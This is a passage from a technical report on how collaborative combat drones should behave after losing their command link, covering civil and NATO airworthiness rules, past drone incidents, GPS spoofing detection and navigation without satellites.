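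The alternative is a separate arrangement for every type of drone. Martin Koschel of Reliable Robotics, who worked on DO-400, says the FAA had been recording aircraft-specific procedures case by case in long waivers. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*, which quotes him, notes that the guidance would become official only after the FAA had considered it. Three years later, in its June 2026 status list, the FAA (2026) still had DO-400 among the published standards awaiting its action. The agency planned to respond with an issue paper, which it normally uses to settle a question on a particular certification project, but the list gave no number, title or completion date for the paper.

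International rules are also moving slowly. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes a recommendation to postpone ICAO's standards for international drone operations to November 2030. IFATCA is the international federation of air traffic controllers.

DO-400 is for civil aircraft, and the Air Force doesn't have to follow it. It is still relevant to a CCA on a training flight at home, which may share controllers, and sometimes airspace, with airliners. Over a battlefield, the enemy would know where to wait for a CCA that flew a published approach to a published runway.

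### Two tests of predictability

Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center simulated cargo drones flying into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas to test how much a predictable lost-link procedure would disturb other traffic. They used nine routes: four ordinary ones, four that followed the lost-link procedure, and a detour around the busiest airspace. Eleven simulated Cessna Caravans flew each route, ten minutes apart, for 99 flights in all. For the surrounding traffic, the simulation replayed about 4,700 real flights from the morning of 18 January 2022.

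For each drone, the researchers counted how many other aircraft came too close, which near an airport meant within 1,000 feet vertically and 3 nautical miles horizontally. On the routes from the northwest, southwest and northeast, the median was two or three aircraft whether or not the drone followed the lost-link procedure. From the southeast, it was five on the ordinary route and six on the lost-link route, because going directly to the start of the approach took the drone over Dallas–Fort Worth International. The detour reduced the median to three.

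The averages hide how much the number of aircraft a drone met on the same route depended on when it flew. In the most extreme case, the count ranged from zero to eight. The recorded aircraft couldn't move aside and the simulated drones took no avoiding action, so the counts measure how much work controllers would face rather than how many collisions would follow. The test also covered only one morning with little stormy weather. Even so, the southeastern route should warn planners that a predictable procedure can still send the aircraft through the worst airspace.

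A procedure also helps only if the controller notices in time that the aircraft has started it. *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012) examined this problem. It was a master's project at George Mason University, sponsored by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. In the team's sample procedure, the drone changes its transponder code when it loses its link and makes its first maneuver three minutes later. The team fitted a curve to controllers' reaction times from an earlier MITRE experiment and ran 200,000 random trials.

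The simulated controllers noticed after 57 seconds on average, and 2.6 percent had not noticed when the drone maneuvered. The fitted curve gives the chance of missing the change for any waiting time t, in seconds:

chance of missing it = e^(−((t − 3) ÷ 56.7)^1.14)

By that formula, a wait of two minutes would leave about 10 percent of controllers unaware of the change, and a wait of one minute about 37 percent. The small percentages depend heavily on the shape of the curve. When the team used a bell curve with nearly the same average instead, the share still unaware after three minutes fell from 2.6 percent to almost nothing. The original data came from controllers at a simulated workstation, and the model did not include the possibility that the drone's pilot would phone them first.

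In a second exercise, the students sent a drone and three airliners toward the same patch of sky at 35,000 feet. If the drone was unresponsive but predictable, the software had to keep the other aircraft the usual 5 nautical miles away from it. If nobody knew what the drone would do next, the distance rose to 15 nautical miles, which closed off nine times the area, and the software could no longer keep all the aircraft apart. The students warned that the program solved conflicts differently from a human controller, so this is weak evidence about workload. The ninefold increase in area doesn't depend on the software, though, and an air battle manager who has lost track of a CCA would face the same problem.

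### A profile that needed a working engine

The best-documented failure of a lost-link profile is the Nogales crash of April 2006. The border agency's Predator B lost its fuel supply when the pilot switched from a frozen console to a second one. When the aircraft began to lose height, he thought the second console had frozen too. A technician switched off the ground transmitter to force the aircraft into its lost-link profile, which would have been sensible if the engine had been running.

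The procedure called for a climb to 15,000 feet and a preset course until contact returned. The aircraft began to fly the profile, but without power it could only glide. It sank below the ground station's line of sight, so the crew couldn't regain contact through the station. The aircraft had also switched off its backup satellite link to save its battery, and the automatic ignition couldn't work without that link. The aircraft hit a hillside within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

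Investigators then found problems with the lost-link profile. The pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, below the protected airspace over the border, which ran from 14,000 to 16,000 feet. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the border agency, pilots were supposed to raise this setting as the aircraft moved away from its takeoff area, and one had not understood the consequences of failing to do so. The contractor who drew the route had picked its points from a satellite-imagery website, where some images were up to three years old. The NTSB asked for a route that would, at a minimum, end where the aircraft could crash safely.

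The controllers knew none of this and expected the aircraft to return to its airfield, as it had after earlier failures. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA found that the operating agency had changed the profile without telling the controllers, and that the new profile didn't match the one the FAA had authorized. The controllers didn't know where the aircraft was for nearly three hours.

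One thing remains unexplained. A log recorded 16 console lockups since the previous December, and investigators who tried to reproduce the fault could not.

### A profile that the aircraft did not follow

On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. A Navy spokesman in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said its program should have brought it straight back to the airfield to land. Instead, it flew 23 miles north and northwest, into the restricted airspace around the capital. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that it was about 40 miles from Washington.

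The operators regained control by moving to another ground station. The Navy told FlightGlobal it had found a "software anomaly", and it restricted the helicopter's operations. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that an operator's action also contributed. The code behind the anomaly is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the return program failed to start or started and sent the helicopter the wrong way.

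At Nogales the aircraft tried to follow its lost-link profile but lacked the power. The Fire Scout had enough power but didn't follow its route, and drawing that route more carefully would not have prevented this. Preventing it would have required a separate check on where the aircraft was going, or a person with another way to reach it. The Navy's operators had a second ground station, but a CCA far from its base might have only the link that has just failed.

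### When a friendly fighter has to end the flight

American forces have shot down one of their own armed drones because nobody could control it. On 13 September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan stopped responding and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. A spokesman told Smithsonian magazine that the order to fire came only after every attempt to regain control had failed (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*).

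Officials first said that a crewed aircraft had brought the Reaper down. *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) gives a fuller account, which the New York Times drew from leaked Pentagon documents. An F-15E hit the Reaper's engine with a Sidewinder missile as the drone neared Tajikistan. At the last minute, the ground controller regained the link and steered the drone into a mountainside.

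A Reaper that loses its link is supposed to fly its emergency route, but it is hard to believe that anyone intended a route out of Afghanistan into Tajikistan. The aircraft may still have been receiving enough signal that it never declared its link lost, or it may equally have started an emergency route with a bad waypoint. The late return of control fits either explanation, and none of these accounts settles the question.

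Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a large jet-powered drone that Sukhoi designed to work with the crewed Su-57 fighter, is closer to a CCA. On 5 October 2024, a Russian fighter flying near an Okhotnik shot it down with a missile over eastern Ukraine. The wreckage fell near Kostiantynivka, on the Ukrainian side of the front. The Russians had presumably lost control of the drone and wanted to keep it from the enemy, but Russia has not explained the shootdown publicly. It is not known whether the link failed, whether jamming was the cause, or what the Okhotnik's contingency logic should have done. If the aim was secrecy, the shootdown only partly achieved it, because Ukrainian forces had the debris to examine.

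Both air forces happened to have a fighter close enough to act, but planners cannot count on that. A jet that may come down in enemy territory needs a last step it can carry out on its own, such as turning back while it still has fuel or ending its flight at a place chosen in advance.

The drone might also evade the fighter sent to intercept it. Diotalevi reports that ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft has approved a warning to intercepting pilots that a drone's collision-avoidance system stays active after the link is lost and may steer it away from any aircraft that comes close. This is a nuisance with a civil cargo drone, but a CCA's software for evading enemy fighters could make a friendly interception much harder, unless the jet can still recognize the interceptor as friendly without its command link.

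### Coming home through friendly air defenses

A fast jet flying in from enemy territory without talking to anyone looks like an attack to a missile battery's crew. Crewed aircraft face this danger too. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A pilot can at least call on the radio, turn away or find another way in, but a CCA without a link can only do what its profile provides for.

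The usual protection combines an agreed corridor, with set altitudes and times in which defenders expect friendly aircraft, and identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a defender's radio sends a coded challenge and equipment on the aircraft replies. IFF doesn't need the command link, but it too depends on radios, antennas and electrical power, so the damage that cuts the link may also stop the reply. At Nogales, the Predator B shut off its transponder and other equipment to save its battery, and controllers lost its identity and altitude. The NTSB recommended keeping the transponder powered after an engine failure. A combat jet's IFF should be on the same protected power supply.

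Both protections can expire while a jet holds to regain its link. If the corridor is open from 14:00 to 14:30, a jet that holds for half an hour may arrive after it closes. IFF codes change on a schedule, so a jet that returns after a change needs the next set already on board. The profile therefore has to base the length of the hold on the corridor's timetable as well as the fuel.

When a supervisor notices that a drone has gone silent, a command center could tell air-defense batteries which corridor the drone will use and when. The accuracy of that message depends on how well the supervisor knows the drone's fuel, its profile and when it declared the link lost. In the 2009 case, the message would have been wrong because the Reaper never turned for home.

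Predictable behavior creates a risk in combat that it doesn't create in Texas. An enemy who jams several CCAs and watches them all climb to the same altitude, circle the same point and fly the same route home can put a missile battery on that route. One answer is to load several profiles before the mission, give friendly forces all of them, and have the drone choose by a rule that changes from day to day. Friendly air defenders then have more corridors to watch and more chances to make a mistake.

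### What the fighter leader needs to know

Five minutes after a CCA loses its link, it could be anywhere within 75 kilometers of its last known position. A radar contact in that area might be the missing drone or an enemy. The supervising pilot also risks colliding with the drone, which may pass through the fighter's altitude if it climbs to regain its link.

A pilot who knows the profile has only a short stretch of one route to search after the same five minutes. The fighter's computer could use the last status message to draw the expected path on the pilot's display, marking when the drone should reach its holding point and when it must leave. Some doubt would remain, because the fighter and the drone may register the link failure at different times. If only the signal from the drone to the fighter is lost, the pilot may believe the drone is heading home while it is still carrying out its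 last order.

Planners can reduce the risk of collision by giving each drone its own band of altitudes for lost link and a first turn away from the formation. If the link would have come back in another few seconds, the drone leaves the formation unnecessarily. Crewed formations accept a similar drawback in cloud, where a pilot who loses sight of the leader turns away before doing anything else.

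### A base under attack and a profile out of date

An enemy missile may close a CCA's runway while the jet is out of contact. The jet would then arrive unaware of the closure, with only its landing reserve left. In the fuel example, 200 kilograms is enough for ten minutes of cruise, or 120 kilometers into the headwind, which may not be enough to reach another runway. A larger reserve would shorten either the hold or the mission.

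A satellite or a powerful ground transmitter could repeatedly broadcast a short list of open runways, which a jet might still receive even if it can't exchange messages with its supervisor. The jet would have to authenticate the list, since a false one could send every CCA that has lost its link to the wrong place. Without a broadcast, the jet can choose its base while it still has enough fuel to reach a second one, and use its own sensors to look for craters before it commits to landing, though a camera may miss an unexploded bomb.

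The rest of the profile also goes out of date when an enemy battery moves under the route home, a tanker takes over the holding area, or the jet burns more fuel in a fight than planned. At Nogales, an outdated lost-link altitude could have taken a healthy aircraft out of its protected airspace, even on a quiet patrol. A CCA that flies from one task to another needs a new profile whenever its old one stops being safe. The supervising pilot can't be expected to type it in during combat, so software on the fighter or at the command center would have to prepare it, and the drone would have to check it against its own fuel and terrain data.

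If the link drops halfway through an update to the lost-link profile, the jet could end up with the new route and the old altitudes. The safe method is to store the new profile separately, check that it is complete, and switch to it in one step. The jet then reports the version number it is using, so that its supervisor and the air defenses can work from the same profile. If the link fails before that report gets through, they have to allow for both the old route home and the new one.

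Each profile also needs an expiry time. A jet whose newest profile has expired might fall back on a simpler one that needs little fresh information, such as flying to a holding area well behind friendly lines and then to the base with the longest-lasting corridor. Whoever approves that fallback has to assume the jet will use it in the worst conditions of the war, when the planners' other assumptions are already out of date.

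## Jammed navigation, false positions and false commands

A jet that has lost only its link can still find its holding point, its corridor and its runway. If its position estimate is wrong as well, it can follow the profile exactly and still fly into a hillside or across a border, with no supervisor in contact to notice. An enemy who jams the link will probably attack satellite navigation too, because its signals are weak. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometers up, so the signal from a transmitter of equal power 100 kilometers from the jet would arrive about 40,000 times as strong.

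Jamming leaves the jet's receiver without a position. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, giving the jet a wrong position and sometimes the wrong time. A jet can detect jamming quickly and switch to its backups, but spoofing may go unnoticed until the jet is far off course.

The U.S. Army seems to regard spoofing as more dangerous than jamming to civil aircraft near its White Sands test range in New Mexico. Some tests there use false GPS signals, and the Army placed powerful jammers along the perimeter to drown out those signals before they could mislead passing pilots, according to Todd Humphreys, a University of Texas engineer cited in Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). Jamming also has risks. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that a plane lost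 GPS during military jamming in New Mexico in May 2026 and later hit a mountainside, killing four people. The pilots had just told controllers that they could see the airport, and investigators have not yet determined the cause.

### Interference in civil airspace

Interference with aircraft navigation has become common. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, received 67 percent more reports of jamming and 193 percent more reports of spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. Russian interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights around the Baltic in the first four months of 2025, according to a report by Sweden and five neighbors (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*). On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

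Pilots report only 2.6 to 8.1 percent of these events, according to slides from ICAO (2026). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, according to Aviation Week figures cited in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). A quarter of them happened during approach, when an aircraft has little room for error.

Airliners use unencrypted satellite navigation signals, and the interference that affects them is usually aimed at something else. A CCA may have better protection, but it would be the intended target, so we can't use civil rates to predict how often it would lose satellite navigation.

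### How far an inertial system drifts

An inertial navigation system needs no signal from outside the aircraft, so an enemy can't jam it. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds up the movements from a known starting point. Small measurement errors add up too, so the calculated position drifts from the true one.

Defense Advancement's *Advanced Solutions for Defense Modernization*, a supplier listing, gives the drift of some military navigation units as 0.2 to 1.0 nautical mile an hour without GPS. After 40 minutes without correction, the error would be about 250 meters at the low end of that range and 1.2 kilometers at the high end. Either error may be acceptable in a return corridor 10 kilometers wide, but both are too large for finding a runway 45 meters wide.

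The listed drift is also a median, so half of all errors are larger. If the errors follow a bell curve in each direction, the circle that contains 95 percent of them has a radius of

95 percent radius = 2.08 × drift rate × time

After 40 minutes the radius is about 2.6 kilometers. After 78 minutes it reaches 5 kilometers, the distance to the edge of the corridor for a jet flying down the middle.

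Growing position error can shorten the hold more than fuel does. The jet in the earlier fuel example could hold for 50 minutes in still air and then fly home in 40. If it loses satellite navigation together with its link, and the corridor runs all the way to the base, it has to leave after 38 minutes to stay inside the corridor with 95 percent confidence. The contingency logic therefore has to track position error as well as fuel, and end the hold when either reaches its limit.

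The jet needs more precise guidance to land. A standard radio landing beam extends at least 10 degrees to either side of the runway's centerline, or 3.5 kilometers at a distance of 20 kilometers, so a jet 2.6 kilometers off course could still pick up the beam and follow it down. The profile should record which bases have a landing aid that works without satellites, and give those bases priority once GPS has failed.

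### Protecting the satellite signal

Civil GPS signals follow a published format, so other transmitters can imitate them. American military receivers can use M-code, an encrypted signal that an enemy can't generate without the key. Defense Advancement lists M-code as an option for the same inertial units. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming, though, and a delayed copy of a genuine signal can still produce a wrong position. A receiver that falls back on civil signals when it loses the encrypted ones loses its protection against imitation while it is under attack. The contingency logic should treat a position from civil signals in a jammed area as unconfirmed.

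A directional antenna helps against both jamming and spoofing. It combines the outputs of several small elements so that reception drops sharply in the direction of an interfering transmitter. It can also measure where signals come from. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, so a full set of signals from one direction is probably false. The antenna can suppress only a limited number of transmitters at once, and it may lose the signal of any satellite in the same direction as a suppressed transmitter.

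Civil aviation is far behind. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future, but notes that a standards group has only just begun to evaluate such antennas for civil aircraft. Which antennas the FQ-42 and FQ-44 carry is not public.

### Testing one position against another

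A jet can look for spoofing by comparing its satellite position with its inertial one. The navigation software uses the inertial system to predict where the next satellite position should fall. It then squares the difference and scales it by the spread it expects from ordinary errors:

d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the difference between the two positions, and S is a matrix that describes the expected spread. If the spread σ is the same to the east and to the north, the formula becomes

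d² = (east difference² + north difference²) ÷ σ²

The software rejects the satellite position if d² exceeds a threshold. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) explains how engineers take the threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. For 99.7 percent of genuine positions to pass, the threshold in two dimensions must be 11.6. With an expected spread of 30 meters, the software rejects any position more than 102 meters from the prediction.

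At one check a second, a 0.3 percent rejection rate produces about 11 false alarms an hour, so the software should wait for several failures in a row before it reports spoofing. Real signals can also be worse than the model assumes. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) notes that reflections and weak signals raise the test value even when nobody is spoofing.

The test easily catches a sudden jump. If the satellite position moves by 500 meters at once, d² is about 278. A false position that drifts from the true one at half a meter per second passes every check, because it hardly changes from one second to the next. Each time it passes, the software uses it to correct the inertial position, so the next prediction shifts toward the false position and the difference between them stays small. After 40 minutes the jet is 1.2 kilometers off course.

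Half a meter per second is also about one nautical mile an hour, the rate at which an ordinary inertial system drifts. A satellite position that slowly moves away from the inertial one therefore matches the situation the software is designed to handle, in which the satellite position is correct and the inertial system is drifting.

One defense is to add up the test values over time. If a small, steady offset raises the average value of d² from 2 to 3, a single check would rarely detect it, but the total over 100 independent checks would average 300, above the 99.7 percent threshold of about 259. This works only if the offset hasn't already pulled the inertial position toward it. The jet can therefore keep a second inertial position that it never corrects with satellite data. This second position drifts, and after 40 minutes its error is a kilometer or more, so it can't reliably reveal a false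 offset much smaller than that.

Honeywell, which makes navigation equipment, tested such a monitor in simulation. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) reports that the monitor met a 99 percent target for sudden offsets larger than 0.3 nautical miles, about 560 meters. When the false position moved away at constant speed, the engineers could claim 99 percent only at about 50 meters per second. When it accelerated away, success fell to 93 percent. When the monitor detected spoofing, it ignored the satellites and continued on the inertial position. The tests used a compact civil sensor in straight and level flight. With a fighter's better inertial system, the monitor should detect smaller offsets, but hard maneuvers would add errors that the simulation did not include.

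Other instruments can narrow the gap. A barometer gives an independent height, and a radar altimeter measures the distance to the ground, which the jet can compare with its terrain map. EASA (2026) lists abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed, and shifts in time, as symptoms of spoofing. False time would be especially harmful to a CCA out of contact, because it needs the correct time to know when its corridor is open, use the right IFF codes and check the time stamps on its orders. The jet needs an onboard clock that a satellite signal can reset only after passing a separate test.

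### The 2012 test in New Mexico

The best-documented early demonstration of spoofing against a drone took place at White Sands on 19 June 2012. Todd Humphreys and his team had proposed it to the Department of Homeland Security, which agreed on condition that they supply the people and equipment, including the drone. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*, the aircraft was an $80,000 Hornet Mini helicopter whose software combined data from an altimeter, a magnetometer, inertial sensors and a civil GPS receiver.

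The team, about a kilometer away, diverted the helicopter from its flight path, according to Radionavigation Lab's *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012). Inertial sensors alone did not protect the helicopter, because its software still accepted the false GPS data. The manufacturer had a mode for flying without GPS, but sUAS News' *Adaptive Flight works with University of Texas for GPS spoofing tests* (2012) reports that it was off because the purpose was to test a drone that relied on GPS. The result shows that spoofing can steer an aircraft that uses unencrypted signals and has no effective cross-check, but it is weak evidence about a military jet that has encrypted signals and an effective cross-check.

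### The drone that Iran captured

Iran says it had already done the same thing to a military drone. In December 2011 it obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance aircraft. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor anonymously that a Revolutionary Guards unit had jammed the drone's communications and then given it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said the unit jammed the link first because then "you force the bird into autopilot" (quoted by Silicon UK).

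American officials denied Iran's claim to have hijacked a U.S. drone, and one told Fox News it was "ludicrous". The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted it in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). Experts quoted by Iran Times questioned whether Iranian air defenses could even have detected a stealthy aircraft. According to a WIRED article excerpted in Radionavigation Lab's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), the feat would be much harder than Iran suggested but not implausible.

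The engineer said the drone was over Kashmar, about 225 kilometers inside Iran, according to The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011). If his account is true, the false signals defeated or bypassed any encrypted GPS on board, and the inertial system failed to expose them. Neither the drone's navigation records nor its contingency logic is public, so a malfunction remains possible. Even if the story is false, the sequence it describes is a sensible test case for a CCA, because an aircraft that loses its link also loses the supervisor who might notice that its reported position is wrong.

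### Navigating by terrain, images and magnetism

Without satellites, a jet has to compare its surroundings with stored data to stop inertial drift. Terrain matching compares the heights measured by a radar altimeter with a stored map. It works poorly over the sea or flat ground, and the radar's transmissions may reveal the jet. Visual matching compares camera images with stored pictures and transmits nothing, but it fails in cloud and over featureless desert.

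Magnetic matching uses small variations in the Earth's magnetic field caused by the rocks below. These variations are roughly 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometers, compared with a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. Weather and darkness don't affect them, but the aircraft's own electronics and metal can produce interference 100 to 1,000 times as large, which the software has to subtract.

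In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*, Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) report flying a magnetic navigation system made by their employer, Q-CTRL, for more than 6,700 kilometers over Australia in a Cessna Caravan. Acubed, an Airbus subsidiary, describes its larger American campaign in *Magnetic Navigation at Scale*, with 150 flight hours between 200 airports.

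| Flight test | Speed information given to the system | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Muradoğlu and colleagues, 3,600 feet, 365 km | Speed in three dimensions | 22 m |
| Muradoğlu and colleagues, 3,600 feet, 365 km | Airspeed only | 515 m |
| Muradoğlu and colleagues, 15,000–19,000 feet, 300 km | Airspeed only | 2,000 m |
| Acubed, many routes | Not stated | Under 74 m at best |

The 22-meter result is the least relevant to a jet without satellites, because Muradoğlu and colleagues say such a system would have only its airspeed sensors to draw on. In the 515-meter flight, the inertial system alone ended 19 kilometers off course, so magnetic matching was 38 times as accurate. But 19 kilometers in little more than an hour is far worse than the drift listed for military units, so the error in meters is a better guide than the ratio. Wind, which airspeed doesn't show, may explain part of the 19-kilometer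 error.

Magnetic matching helps most on long flights, because its error stays within bounds while inertial error keeps growing. An inertial system that drifts one nautical mile an hour is off by 2 kilometers after about 65 minutes, so a magnetic fix accurate to 2 kilometers would add little on a 40-minute trip home. A fix accurate to 515 meters becomes useful after about 17 minutes.

None of these results comes from a fighter in combat. Muradoğlu and colleagues say the technology still needs testing in hard military maneuvers and over water, and that public magnetic maps have a resolution of only about 3 kilometers. Acubed's system met the en-route flight standard in every scenario, but that standard is much looser than the one for landing.

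The U.S. Air Force has run magnetic navigation in real time on a C-17 transport, and the Air Force Test Center's *MagNav Project Successfully Demonstrates Real-Time Magnetic Navigation* describes GPS as a single point of failure. In August 2026 Northrop Grumman began flying magnetic and visual navigation together on its Lumberjack attack drone, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Test Flies Lumberjack One-Way Attack System With Magnet Navigation*. A camera can help where the magnetic map is poor, and a magnetometer still works in cloud. Miller, Jonas and colleagues (2024) report four test flights of a combined inertial and GPS unit designed for the F-16. The government owns the unit's open architecture, which should make it easier to add sensors such as magnetometers and cameras later.

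### Checking who sent an order

An enemy might also try to send the jet false orders. The usual defense is a message authentication code, a short number attached to each order. The sender's equipment calculates the code from the order and a secret key, and the jet repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results differ, the jet discards the order, because somebody without the key wrote or changed it. With a 64-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right.

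A recorded copy of a genuine order would still carry a correct code, so each order also needs a counter number that the code covers. The jet rejects any number it has already accepted. A counter keeps working when false satellite signals have corrupted the clock, though it can't show how long a new message has been delayed.

Heartbeats need the same protection. If the jet accepted false ones, an enemy could keep it from declaring lost link. But a message that fails authentication shouldn't trigger the contingency logic by itself, or anyone with a transmitter could send the jet home. The safest response is to ignore the message, leave the link timer running and report the attempt to the supervisor.

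As with its IFF codes, the jet needs the next key on board before a scheduled change, or it will reject genuine orders. An enemy may recover the keys from a jet that comes down in its territory, so each aircraft should have its own keys, which the supervisors can cancel without cutting off the others. How the American CCAs manage their keys is not public.

Civil aviation has weaker defenses. In November 2026 the U.S. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the FAA needed to do more against attacks on aviation communications, according to its *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*. A CCA on a training flight would be safer if its supervisor relayed controllers' instructions over the authenticated link than if the aircraft acted on them directly.

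### When a genuine order breaks a limit

Authentication shows that an order came from equipment with the right key, but the order may still be wrong if the pilot mistyped a coordinate, the fighter's computer malfunctioned or an enemy gained control of an authorized console. So the jet has to check every order against its own limits, including the terrain, the edge of its permitted area and the fuel it needs to reach a runway.

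Suppose a pilot orders a CCA down to 300 meters, and a 900-meter ridge lies ahead. The jet should reject the order, continue with the last safe one, and report which limit the new order would break and what altitude is available. If it instead descended to a safe 1,200 meters without telling the pilot, the pilot might fly through that altitude believing the drone was far below. The jet should still reject the order if the downlink has failed and it can't send an explanation.

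Some limits, such as a fuel reserve, protect only the aircraft. A supervisor may reasonably use up a CCA's reserve to save a crewed fighter, knowing that the drone will probably crash. But one pilot in the middle of a fight shouldn't be able to remove limits that protect people on the ground. Planners could specify before the flight who, if anyone, may override each limit, and require a separate confirmation from that person. There is no public information on which limits a supervisor can override on the FQ-42 and FQ-44.

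These checks are only as accurate as the jet's estimate of its position. If spoofing shifts that estimate 20 kilometers east, the jet may refuse a safe turn because it seems to lead over a border, or accept a dangerous one. Monitors that enforce limits in flight have the same weakness. If the link still works, the supervising fighter could measure the jet's distance and bearing by radar and send it a position, which the jet would test like any other measurement. That position would include the fighter's navigation error, and if the aircraft are close together, the same false signal may be misleading both.

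## What airworthiness rules require, and when a flight must be ended

A jet that has lost its link and accepts a false position can leave its permitted area, and nobody can turn it back. To prevent this, airworthiness authorities require a lost-link plan before they approve the aircraft, and test ranges may also require a way to end the flight immediately. NATO and the U.S. Defense Department wrote the main public rulebooks before the CCA program began, and some of the rules are poorly suited to a CCA.

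### What the NATO standard covers

NATO's *STANAG 4671* is an airworthiness code for fixed-wing military drones. It applies mainly to those with a takeoff weight of 150 to 20,000 kilograms that regularly share airspace with other traffic. The American CCAs are much smaller than an F-16, which weighs about 19,000 kilograms fully loaded, so their weight wouldn't exclude them. If one country's authority finds that a drone complies, other NATO countries that have ratified the standard should be quicker to approve it for flight in their airspace.

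NATO adapted the code from European rules for small civil airplanes. According to Edition 1, the requirements may not be enough for drones with "unconventional, novel or extremely complex features", or for drones that fly very differently from light aircraft. The code also doesn't cover navigation requirements, weapon release, supersonic flight or deliberate interference with the command link. It also excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which nobody has set the flight profile in advance or the crew can't predict what the aircraft will do.

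The current edition, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), keeps all of those exclusions. It adds a paragraph on cybersecurity that was not in NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2017). Cybersecurity remains outside the code, but NATO now recognizes that it may create safety risks and should be considered.

National authorities have to fill the gaps in the standard. *Certified Category UAS*, guidance from DASA, Australia's military aviation safety authority, accepts Edition 3 only with extra requirements. DASA noted in about 2021 that designers and authorities had not yet used the standard much, so it lacked a proven safety record. DASA reads Edition 3 as allowing for automated contingency logic, because planners generally program the behavior for each mission and can predict the result. If a drone can fly non-deterministically,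 the applicant must propose further requirements for DASA to approve, but only for behavior that could directly harm airworthiness.

For a CCA, a stored route home meets the standard. Software that plots a new route around enemy radars it has just detected probably doesn't. Even if the software always gives the same output for the same input, a supervisor who doesn't know what the jet has detected can't predict its path. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer a simple, easily certified lost-link profile, even when a tactical route would give the jet a better chance of surviving.

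### The crew's opportunity to intervene

In Edition 1, clause USAR.1329 requires that the crew be able to choose at any time between an automatic mode, in which the drone flies a loaded plan, and a semi-automatic mode, in which they command its altitude, heading and airspeed. They must also "have the opportunity to intervene at any time during the flight" to keep it safe. The exceptions include emergencies such as total loss of the data link, and the last part of a landing, when the drone is too low to climb away safely.

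The rules must make an exception for link loss, since nobody can command an aircraft that receives nothing. The exception is harder to apply when the loss of contact is deliberate. A fighter pilot who keeps radio silence can still break it to intervene, though doing so reveals the fighter's position. If planners send a CCA beyond the range of every available link, nobody can intervene, even though nothing has failed and there is no emergency. An authority would have to write a special condition for that flight, which the code allows for unusual designs and uses.

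### Requirements for the command link

Edition 1 has a separate part on the command link. The table gives its main clauses, with the likely consequences for a CCA.

| Clause | Requirement | Consequence for a CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1603 | No single failure may lead to a hazardous or worse event | The jet needs a second link, or contingency logic that makes losing the link safe |
| 1607 | The crew can see the link's maximum range and gets a warning before terrain blocks it | The fighter's display has to allow for both aircraft moving |
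| 1611 | The flight manual states the link's delay, which must not make the flight unsafe | Radio and satellite routes need separate figures |
| 1613 | The authority approves a link-loss strategy, the drone tries to reconnect by itself, and the crew gets a sound and a visual warning | The authority has to approve a method for updating the profile in flight |
| 1615 | The signal stays strong enough in every attitude the design allows, with a warning before the airframe blocks it | Hard maneuvers make this difficult |
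| 1617 | Switching between channels must not make the flight unsafe | The supervisor must know which channel has control |

Under NATO's guidance on clause 1613, the drone should store its flight path on board and try to reach its original control station or any other available one. The control station should also predict the drone's position from its mission plan, its progress before the link was lost and its link-loss strategy, and show that position to the crew. NATO asks only that the drone try to reconnect within a "short reasonable time", so the applicant and the authority have to agree on the time thresholds.

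The clauses are unclear about jamming. Clause 1605 requires protection against electromagnetic interference, which the glossary defines as a disturbance "whether intentional or not". Taken alone, that definition would cover enemy jamming, but NATO excludes the link's security against willful interference from the whole code, and its guidance on the clause is mostly about radios and other equipment interfering with one another. A drone could therefore meet the code with a link that works in peacetime but fails as soon as an enemy jams it.

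### Emergency recovery and the bar on explosives

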